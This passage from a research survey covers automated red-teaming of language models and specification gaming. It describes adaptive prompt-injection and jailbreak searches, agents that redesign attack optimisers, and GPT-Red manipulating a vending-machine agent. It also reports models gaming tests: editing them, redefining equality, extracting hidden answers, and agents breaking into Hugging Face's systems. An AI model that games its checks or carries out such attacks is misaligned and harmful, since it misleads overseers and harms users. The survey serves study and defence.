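| RPO | adds protective wording found by optimisation | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | the same | gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on examples of attacks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
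| StruQ | trains the model on examples of injections | reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of injections | search | 96% |

The other six defences were filters or hidden checks, and most of them failed too. Attack success rates exceeded 90 per cent against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that they had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

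The rates are not comparable between rows, because the benchmarks and goals differ. They also depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47 per cent of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75 per cent with no defence. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences do not improve robustness, which seems too strong for this combination. They expect a larger budget to raise the rate, and they may be right, since they ran the search only once per scenario.

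### Agents that rewrite the attack

People designed the algorithms in all the methods so far, but *Claudini* used coding agents to redesign them. An agent, usually running Claude Opus 4.6, started with code and results for 33 published attacks. It wrote a new variant, ran it within a fixed computing budget, read the result and tried again.

The practice task was to make a model output ten random tokens by optimising a 15-token suffix. Random targets have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so a low loss should reflect good optimisation. The agent ran 100 experiments on three small models in turn. Optuna, a conventional tuning program, tried 100 settings for each of the 25 best published methods. The agent beat the best tuned method by its sixth experiment, and its 82nd version reached a loss about a tenth of that method's.

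The new algorithms also worked on a different task, prompt injection. The researchers tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model hardened against injection and unrelated to the three practice models. On 50 requests, the attack had to make the model output a fixed word instead of doing what the user asked. The best algorithms from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time, while the best tuned baseline succeeded on 82 per cent of requests. On the smaller 8B version, the Claude and Kimi algorithms succeeded on 84 and 92 per cent respectively.

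This is good evidence that the agents had improved the optimiser and not just fitted it to the practice task. It is weaker evidence about practical harm, because making a model output one word is much simpler than making an agent transfer money. The attacks also need the target's weights, and Nasr and colleagues' search had already broken the same model in 96 per cent of their scenarios without using gradients.

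Most of the gains came from recombining published ideas and adjusting settings. The winning version merged parts of existing algorithms and was one of 46 variants that differed only in their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape dead ends, such as changing some tokens at random after a long spell without progress. When Opus started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. *Claudini* proposes attacks of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence. That is reasonable for developers, who have the weights, but a defence that passed might still fail against an attack that uses ideas outside the library.

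Agents can do similar work without access to weights. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent edits the program that generates the prompts, using scores and examples of what failed. On models held out from development, AutoRISE's average success rate was 17 percentage points above the strongest baseline.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red

The largest published effort is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it from GPT-5.5 by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn together. In each round, GPT-Red gets a goal and one place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as a web page or an email body. It tries drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits a final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its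 task. GPT-Red earns nothing for an attack that alters something a real outsider could not control.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses made it probe each one. The whole run used about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

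GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. Because the model had trained against this attacker, the figure is weaker evidence of its resistance to attackers with other methods. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks on held-out tasks and types of attack, which were chosen partly because they had worked before. Some of the recorded failures may be grading errors. OpenAI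 produced all these results itself.

### Does automation match human testers?

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Twenty-nine scenarios appeared both in the contest and in their automated search. The search succeeded on 20 of these (69 per cent), using up to 800 queries per scenario. For each scenario, at least one participant succeeded.

The comparison favours the people because hundreds of them could try a scenario, while the search had one run. If 500 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Individual scores are closer to the search's. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because people did not put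 equal effort into every scenario.

OpenAI reported the opposite in July 2026. In a copy of a 2025 public injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded on 84 per cent of scenarios and people on 13 per cent. Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average success rate, so the human figure probably reflects typical attacks rather than the contestants' combined success. GPT-Red could also query the target repeatedly. GPT-5.5, which wrote a single attack without being able to query the target, did about as well as people.

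On a fixed scenario with a clear test of success and plenty of queries, the best automated attacker is now probably better than most individual testers, but it does not replace them. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The evidence on originality is mixed. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their search results, while OpenAI says its browser attacker found some that had not appeared in its human campaign or in outside reports. Researchers without a laboratory's models and computing also have weaker tools, as the failures of RL-Hammer and PISmith show.

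A fairer contest would give people and programs the same scenarios, feedback and number of queries, and would report individual and combined results for both. It would also need a part in which the contestants choose the scenarios, since people are most likely to keep an advantage there.

### What fixed prompt sets still measure

Many safety tests still run a fixed list of prompts against each model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) says that such benchmarks measure whether a defence holds against a fixed set of attack patterns. Nasr and colleagues' results on AgentDojo show that such benchmarks may reveal little about how a defence holds against an attacker who adapts.

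| Target, with no added defence | Success of one fixed template | Success of search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, a hardened Llama | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Hardening made Llama seven times as safe as measured by the template. Against the search, it mainly raised the median number of queries, from 14 to 37. Part of the gap between the columns arises because the search could make up to 800 tries. A model that resisted 99.5 per cent of independent attempts would still fail at least once in 800 about 98 per cent of the time. But the low medians show that the search seldom needed close to 800 tries.

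Even ordinary software for improving prompts can find ones that draw dangerous replies from a model. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) applied three optimisers designed for harmless tasks to prompts from two public sets. GPT-5.1 rated the danger of each reply from 0 to 1, and the average for the small model Qwen 3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.79. Because the optimisers were set to raise this same rating, some of the increase may reflect errors in GPT-5.1's ratings, but such errors are unlikely to explain all of so large a change.

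Fixed sets of attack prompts are still useful for quick checks. They give every model the same inputs, so a developer can see whether an update has reopened an old weakness. They also approximate an attacker who copies prompts from the internet and gives up if they fail. A poor score is strong evidence of a weakness because anyone can repeat the attack, but a good score is weaker evidence of security and loses value as developers train on the published prompts. For example, GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the dataset from the 2025 contest, although a grading error initially counted one as a success. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, some succeeded, though OpenAI reported a success rate below 4 per cent.

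## Specification gaming

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). Shamsi and colleagues' optimisers may sometimes have done this by exploiting errors in GPT-5.1's ratings. In reinforcement learning, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking. The score the optimiser receives is the proxy reward, and the true reward measures what the designer wants.

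The standard example is a cleaning robot that earns points when its camera detects no mess, so it can earn them by covering the camera instead of cleaning the room. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces the example to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues.

### Neighbouring kinds of failure

Specification gaming differs from a coding error, which is a place where a program departs from what its programmer meant to write. A robot that turns left when told to turn right has a coding error, and it will turn left with or without an optimiser. In specification gaming, the optimiser may work as its designer intended. The two overlap when an optimiser exploits a coding error in its simulator or scorer to raise the score.

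In specification gaming, an optimiser produces output that misleads its scorer, whereas an adversarial example misleads the model under test. If the scorer is a learned model, the same output can be an instance of both. A failure search can game its own oracle in this way, by producing cases that the oracle wrongly counts as failures.

Tampering with the reward signal means corrupting the process that produces the score, for example by damaging a sensor or editing the memory that stores the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking. Other researchers separate it from "reward gaming", in which an agent gets an inappropriately high reward without tampering. Skalse and colleagues find this distinction somewhat imprecise. The robot that covers the camera, for example, interferes with a sensor,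 but through an ordinary action in the room that a better reward function could penalise.

### Three policies and a wider search

Suppose the cleaning robot has three possible policies.

| Policy | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 10 | 10 |
| Cover the camera | 12 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A search over only two policies, cleaning and doing nothing, selects cleaning, which is what the owner wants. If the search also includes covering the camera, it selects that instead. The score rises from 10 to 12 while the true value falls from 10 to 0, although the objective has not changed.

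A larger search budget can have the same effect as a longer list of options. Suppose the search draws policies at random and keeps the one with the highest score. One policy in 10 cleans the room, one in 1,000 covers the camera, and the rest do nothing.

| Policies tried | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
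| 1,000 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

In searches of 10 and then 100 draws, the score and the true value rise together, which would give a designer good reason to trust the score. With 1,000 draws, the score is even higher, but the room is usually dirty.

### The argument and its weak points

The general argument that optimisation tends to find such policies has three premises:

1. The stated objective departs from its purpose somewhere.
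2. At some such place, the score is higher than for honest success.
3. The optimiser can reach that place.

Some objectives seem to match the intended task exactly. For example, you can check a number's prime factorization by testing that each factor is prime and that the factors multiply to the number. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that reducing a rich goal to one number does not prove that hacking must occur, because the number may still rank outcomes correctly for the task. But few objectives are this exact. A test suite checks only some of what a program should do, and a fuzzer's coverage is a stand-in for finding bugs. Even when a rule is exact, the program that applies it can have bugs.

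The second premise fails if the scorer's errors are small. If covering the camera scored 8, cleaning would still win with 10. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives this condition for reward hacking: a bad output receives a higher proxy reward than the best output. It adds that a smaller error can still slow learning. A search that starts from doing nothing may find covering the camera first and keep doing it for a while before it finds cleaning.

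In one respect, though, the second premise is stronger than necessary. An exploit only has to outscore the honest work that the optimiser can actually do. If the room is too dirty for the robot to clean, honest work scores zero, and covering the camera wins with any positive score. Gaming should therefore be more common on harder tasks.

As for the third premise, a weak optimiser may never find the flaw. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model of an agent, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising the proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, however little information is available, some proxy does better than the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Stopping the room-cleaning search at 100 draws limits the optimiser in this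 way. This defence works only while the designer knows roughly where to stop, and it becomes less useful as optimisers improve.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy could lead an optimiser astray at all. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) the same under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

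J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Suppose J₁ is the score, J₂ is the true value, π is cleaning the room and π′ is covering the camera. Then J₁(π) = 10 is less than J₁(π′) = 12, but J₂(π) = 10 is greater than J₂(π′) = 0, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Without the camera policy, the pair is unhackable, because cleaning ranks above doing nothing under both rewards.

An incomplete objective can pass this test. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the score counts only the attic and bedroom, no combination scores higher than another while being worth less. A score that counts only the attic fails the test, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

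However, the score that counts two rooms fails once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1. Tossing a coin and cleaning the attic only on heads scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 on average, so the coin toss gets the higher score even though it is worth less.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. On the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions by chance, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.)

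The proof is easiest to follow for a robot that may choose a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose the two rewards, the true value and the score, agree on which policy is best and which is worst. If the robot plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, both rewards rise steadily as λ goes from 0 to 1. Suppose a third policy has the same true value as the mixture with λ = 0.6 but the same score as the mixture with λ = 0.3. The mixture with λ = 0.45 then has a higher score than this policy but a lower true value. Such reversals are impossible only if the two values of λ are equal for every policy, which means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

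The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. For a finite list of policies, however, there is normally an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the exact condition for this exception, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) must not all lie on one line.

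The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit, because it counts every reversal, however small or unlikely. By this definition, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, even though training on dishes has no realistic chance of producing that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive, and argues that a good definition should specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a pair being hackable gives no information about whether training will produce a good or bad policy. The theorem strongly supports the first premise, but the other two need experiments.

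### Simulator bugs and sudden drops

Some of the oldest evidence comes from evolutionary search. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for cases in which evolved programs or simulated creatures had surprised them, and published 32 of these in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one group, the fitness function (the score that decides which candidates breed) rewarded something other than what the experimenter wanted. In another, which the paper labels "unintended debugging", evolution found and exploited unknown bugs in software or hardware.

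These optimisers found exploits through selection for high scores alone, without any understanding of the simulators. The organisers chose the stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such exploits are. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually fixed the bug and reran the experiment without ever publishing the episode.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran a more controlled test. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then strengthened the optimiser, mostly by using larger neural networks, and compared the proxy reward with the true one.

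In one traffic simulation, a trained program drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars average 20 metres a second. If it stops, the other 20 average 22, and the mean over all 21 is 20 × 22/21, or about 21. The proxy reward is therefore higher when the car stops, even though that car never completes its commute.

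The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies as the optimiser grew stronger, and in four of these cases it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size. The abrupt falls matter most to a designer because results from smaller networks gave little warning of them. In any single run of the room-cleaning search, the true value also falls abruptly, from 10 to 0, on the first draw that covers the camera. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most of the simulations, so a high correlation is poor assurance that a proxy is safe to optimise.

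Four of the nine proxies did no such harm. In one of these, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the game Riverraid for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks scored higher on both rewards, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running. Because Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed, the five in nine that did cause harm are not an estimate of how often real objectives fail.

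### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Gaming is harder to measure in language models, because a program that passes its tests may have solved the task or merely exploited the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by taking tasks from two coding benchmarks and altering a test so that it contradicted the written specification. For instance, if a correct function returns 2 for some input, the altered test might require 3. They told the models to follow the specification, so any program that passed must have violated it.

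OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. In a second version, which kept the original test and added a contradictory one, it passed 54 per cent. On small, self-contained programming problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models edited the tests, against instructions. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected output, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

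Small changes in the set-up greatly affected how often the models cheated. On the small problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of cases under a loosely worded prompt, but in only 1 per cent when instructed to stop and explain any faulty test. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting GPT-5 stop and call for a human reduced its cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

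These models date from 2025. Vaid (2026) tested newer models on similar tasks in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Every agent had instructions not to cheat the tests. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 4 of 68 cases when it could not see other agents' work, and in 30 of 68 when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see such a cheat.

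### Temptation on tasks that look possible

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that a model may interpret a contradictory test as a broken assignment and openly try to fix it. Their own tasks are difficult but appear possible, and most contain a clue that leads to a shortcut. In one, the agent has to use visual details to work out where a photograph was taken, but the photograph's metadata names a file with the coordinates. They count trying to read that file as cheating, but not merely noticing the clue.

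| Agent | Mathematical research | Images | Software engineering | Average of ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 90% | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 93% | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 15% | 78% |

GPT-6 Astra did not cheat on the software engineering tasks, but it tried to use the planted proof or its equivalent in 90 per cent of the mathematical runs. A developer who tested it only on software engineering would therefore miss the cheating. Training against known coding tricks may explain some of this difference, but the benchmark doesn't test that. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

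Their results are some evidence that gaming grows with capability, since earlier models cheated less even when they had found an opportunity. But the trend is not uniform. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest average of the nine agents tested, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from its own tests that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

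Gaming also makes a model's capability hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

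METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
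|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose that in 100 attempts at day-long tasks, a model succeeds honestly in 30, cheats in 40 and fails in 30. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent and the time horizon is shorter than a day. If it counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer than a day. If the cheating attempts are discarded, the model succeeds in 30 of the remaining 60, or 50 per cent, and the horizon is exactly a day.

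Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

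In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents broke in to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

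### Searching benchmarks for ways to cheat

Researchers have begun to search benchmarks for these flaws deliberately. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark in three stages. The agent first works out how the benchmark computes its scores and where the scorer handles anything controlled by the model being tested. It then checks the code for eight known types of flaw. Finally, it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, using only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run.

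BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Nine lines of code were enough on SWE-bench Verified, which runs its tests in the same environment as the agent's code. An agent can therefore add a file that the testing program loads automatically and that marks every test as passed. Wang and colleagues repaired each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. When the agent and scorer share an environment, a local repair usually leaves other exploits available.

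Other audits report much lower figures. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found that frontier models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16 per cent) from five benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives 409 of 1,860 (22 per cent), while *Terminal Wrench* (2026) lists 331 vulnerable tasks. All three report 3,632 recorded hacks and appear to count the same data in different ways, so they don't confirm one another.

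BenchJack probably found so much more because it could read the scorer's code, whereas the attacking models in the other audits saw only the task description. The benchmarks also differ, but both approaches covered Terminal-Bench, where BenchJack's success was nearly total. A contestant without access to the scorer may have to find its weaknesses by trial and error, so the lower figures are closer to what such a contestant would manage in one attempt. The higher figure is a better guide to what an optimiser could achieve with many attempts.

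These audits show that current models can find flaws that allow high scores. They don't measure how often models cheat in normal use, because the auditors told the attacking agents to look for shortcuts. CheatBench and Vaid's experiments test whether models will use a shortcut without such an instruction.

### When the shortcut is permitted

An evolved program's only instructions are its fitness function, so it cannot break a rule. If it exploits a simulator bug, the experimenter has to fix the simulator or the fitness function. A language model also has written instructions, which it may break while raising its score.

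The same action can be helpful under one instruction and cheating under another. Phan and colleagues give the example of an agent that consults an existing proof of a theorem. Someone who only wants a proof may welcome this, but someone who asked for independent work, or who is interviewing the agent for a research job, would not. The prompt in another researcher's chess test asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms, and using a chess engine seems a sensible way to do that. When Phan and colleagues instead asked the agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply.

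Evaluators disagree about how explicit the rule must be. Phan and colleagues rely mostly on implied expectations, because no employer lists every forbidden act and a specific ban may reveal that someone is checking. However, the evaluator then has to judge what the agent should have understood. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands themselves show the purpose, and records ambiguous specification gaming separately. This rule probably misses some real cheating, but its positive findings are easier to defend. *Coding or Cheating?* includes a finding that is hard to defend, since its tables flagged every model for inspecting a build system's configuration on a task that asked them to repair the build.

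It helps to judge the specification and the system separately. A scorer that gives full marks for undone work is defective. The system is also at fault if it broke an instruction or an expectation it could reasonably have recognised. A developer can often tell how much of the problem comes from the wording by stating the rule clearly and rerunning the test. On ImpossibleBench's small problems, a clear rule nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating, so the loose wording explains most of it. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter wording reduced cheating only from 66 to 54 per cent. Those tests were faulty, but a model that cheats after being clearly told to stop and report the fault has also failed.

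## Whether a reported failure is real and exploitable

A search reports a failure whenever its oracle classifies a run as one, but the oracle may be wrong, and even a real failure may be useless to an attacker. Anyone who receives such a report therefore needs to check whether the target really failed, whether an attacker can supply the input that makes it fail, and whether the attacker would gain anything that he couldn't get more easily in another way.

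Suppose a fuzzer finds that a photo viewer crashes when its settings file contains a line of 10,000 characters. Anyone can replay the crash, so the failure is real. But only the computer's owner can edit the file, and an intruder who could edit it could normally already run programs as the owner, so the crash is a bug but not a vulnerability. That changes if the viewer also loads settings from downloaded themes, because a stranger can then supply the long line. It also changes if the viewer runs with administrator rights on a shared machine, because a user who corrupts its memory might gain rights he lacks. The faulty code is the same in all these cases, so nobody can judge exploitability from the crash alone.

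A denial of service in a component that restarts automatically is harder to judge. Take a web server with 50 worker processes, where one malformed request crashes one worker and a supervising program restarts it in 0.2 seconds. The failure is real and anyone on the internet can cause it. But an attacker would need about 250 such requests a second to keep all 50 workers down, and ordinary requests at that rate might overload a small server anyway. If a restart takes 30 seconds, fewer than two requests a second are enough, and the flaw is serious. Restarting can also help an attacker whose exploit works only occasionally, because he can try again after each crash.

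### The altered stop sign

Papers on adversarial examples often cite the danger that someone will alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question whether an attacker would do this, since he could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle alteration may not work on the car's actual system. A safe car must also be able to handle missing signs anyway, because wind can blow them over.

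This argument is convincing but incomplete. A fallen sign is obvious to everyone, and someone will probably put it back up, while a small alteration might last for weeks and affect only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can give an attacker deniability or delay detection, but they don't consider it a requirement, since an attacker who can't make a subtle change can still make an obvious one.

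They also sort attackers by what they are free to supply.

| What the attacker may supply | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody could tell | none found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks normal to a person | a banned visitor's disguise, which has to get past a camera and a guard |
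| Any input that carries a certain payload | spam, or malware that still has to work |
| Anything at all | whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. People who watch a pirated match, for example, will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to keep his changes small. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may alter it only within a small norm limit.

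Researchers who use such limits can reply that they use ε to measure robustness, not to model an attacker. Car-safety testers drive cars into a barrier at a fixed speed so that they can compare cars, although real crashes happen at many speeds. A fixed ε likewise lets RobustBench compare networks built years apart, and a small ε keeps an input's true label from changing. Gilmer and colleagues criticise only papers that claim a security benefit, so their criticism is compatible with this reply.

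The reply justifies the measurement but not every conclusion people draw from it. An attacker with more freedom can do everything a restricted one can, so a network that fails on perturbations within 8/255 will also fail against the freer attacker, but one that passes may still fail when that attacker crops the picture or covers part of it. The test can therefore refute a claim of security much more easily than support one. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign detector that resists tiny perturbations but misses more unaltered signs.

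### How a search multiplies a judge's errors

When a sanitizer stops a program, there is usually little doubt that something went wrong. A judge's verdict on a chat model's reply is much less certain, and a low error rate is less reassuring than it seems.

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate prompts, of which 20 really make the target fail. The judge recognises all 20 but also flags 1 per cent of the rest, which is

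9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100.

The search then reports 120 failures, and only one in six is real. Real failures are so rare that most of the candidates the judge flags are false positives, even though it classifies 99 per cent of all candidates correctly.

So far the judge has only filtered a fixed list, but an optimiser also uses its verdicts to choose what to try next. Suppose the optimiser writes ten variants of each flagged prompt, giving 1,000 variants from the judge's mistakes and 200 from real failures. If the judge wrongly flags half of the 1,000 and a fifth of the 200 still succeed, the new list has 500 false failures and 40 real ones, so only about one in 14 is real. The judge hasn't changed, but it now flags 43 per cent of the new variants that don't make the target fail, because the search has moved to prompts on which the judge makes mistakes. A judge's accuracy on ordinary prompts is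 therefore a poor guide to how it will perform inside a search.

Nasr and colleagues warn that safety classifiers, as learned models, have adversarial examples of their own. In the attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers, a safety classifier's score was part of the attacker's reward, so training could favour prompts that fooled the classifier.

Scores computed without a judge can also mislead in this way. StruQ is meant to stop injected text from making a model print a chosen phrase, and the attacker's reward was based on how probable the phrase became. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score gave no meaningful evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend using scores that closely match real success and examining what the attacks do.

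### 312 flagged failures, 19 confirmed

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) measured how many flagged failures were real. They used a program to produce 1,836 variants of 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark, for example by paraphrasing a request or replacing one social group with another. They sent the originals and the variants to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They flagged a candidate failure when a model refused the original but complied with a variant, according to a majority vote of three safety classifiers.

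The classifiers flagged 312 candidates. Three people then checked whether each variant still asked for something harmful and, if it did or might have, whether the reply provided it. Only 19 candidates (6 per cent) passed both checks.

Better classifiers would have removed only some of the false reports of failure. The reviewers decided that 159 variants had lost the harmful intent of the original. The model may have been right to comply with these, and the classifiers may have been right to label the replies as compliance, but the replies should not have been counted as failures. The classifiers also made clear errors, since 94 of the 135 variants that were still harmful or possibly harmful got replies that the reviewers did not consider compliant.

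Few variants were damaged before the filtering. In a sample of 150, 89 per cent kept their harmful intent, compared with 28 per cent of the flagged variants. This is to be expected if the models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, because a search for answered requests will then collect the harmless ones. Together, the percentages imply that a variant without a clear harmful intent was about 20 times as likely to be flagged as one that had kept it. A tester who checked only the sample would have thought the variants reliable. The program wrote its variants without seeing the models' replies, so an optimiser rewarded for compliance would probably damage more of them.

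Even a confirmed failure can be hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against black people but listed slurs when asked about Asian Americans, and did so again in four repeat runs. Moshood and colleagues count this as a counterexample to a statement in Anthropic's documentation that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", but that statement described results on a particular bias benchmark, and the model had presented its list as useful for education or content moderation. An attacker gains very little from the list, since such words are easy to find. The inconsistency still matters to a developer who wants the model to treat groups alike.

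The figure of 19 is uncertain because the reviewers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.557 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even if every case they left undecided were a real failure, the total would be only 59 out of 312. The study could not measure how many real failures the classifiers missed, because people checked only the flagged cases.

### How coding agents gamed their own test

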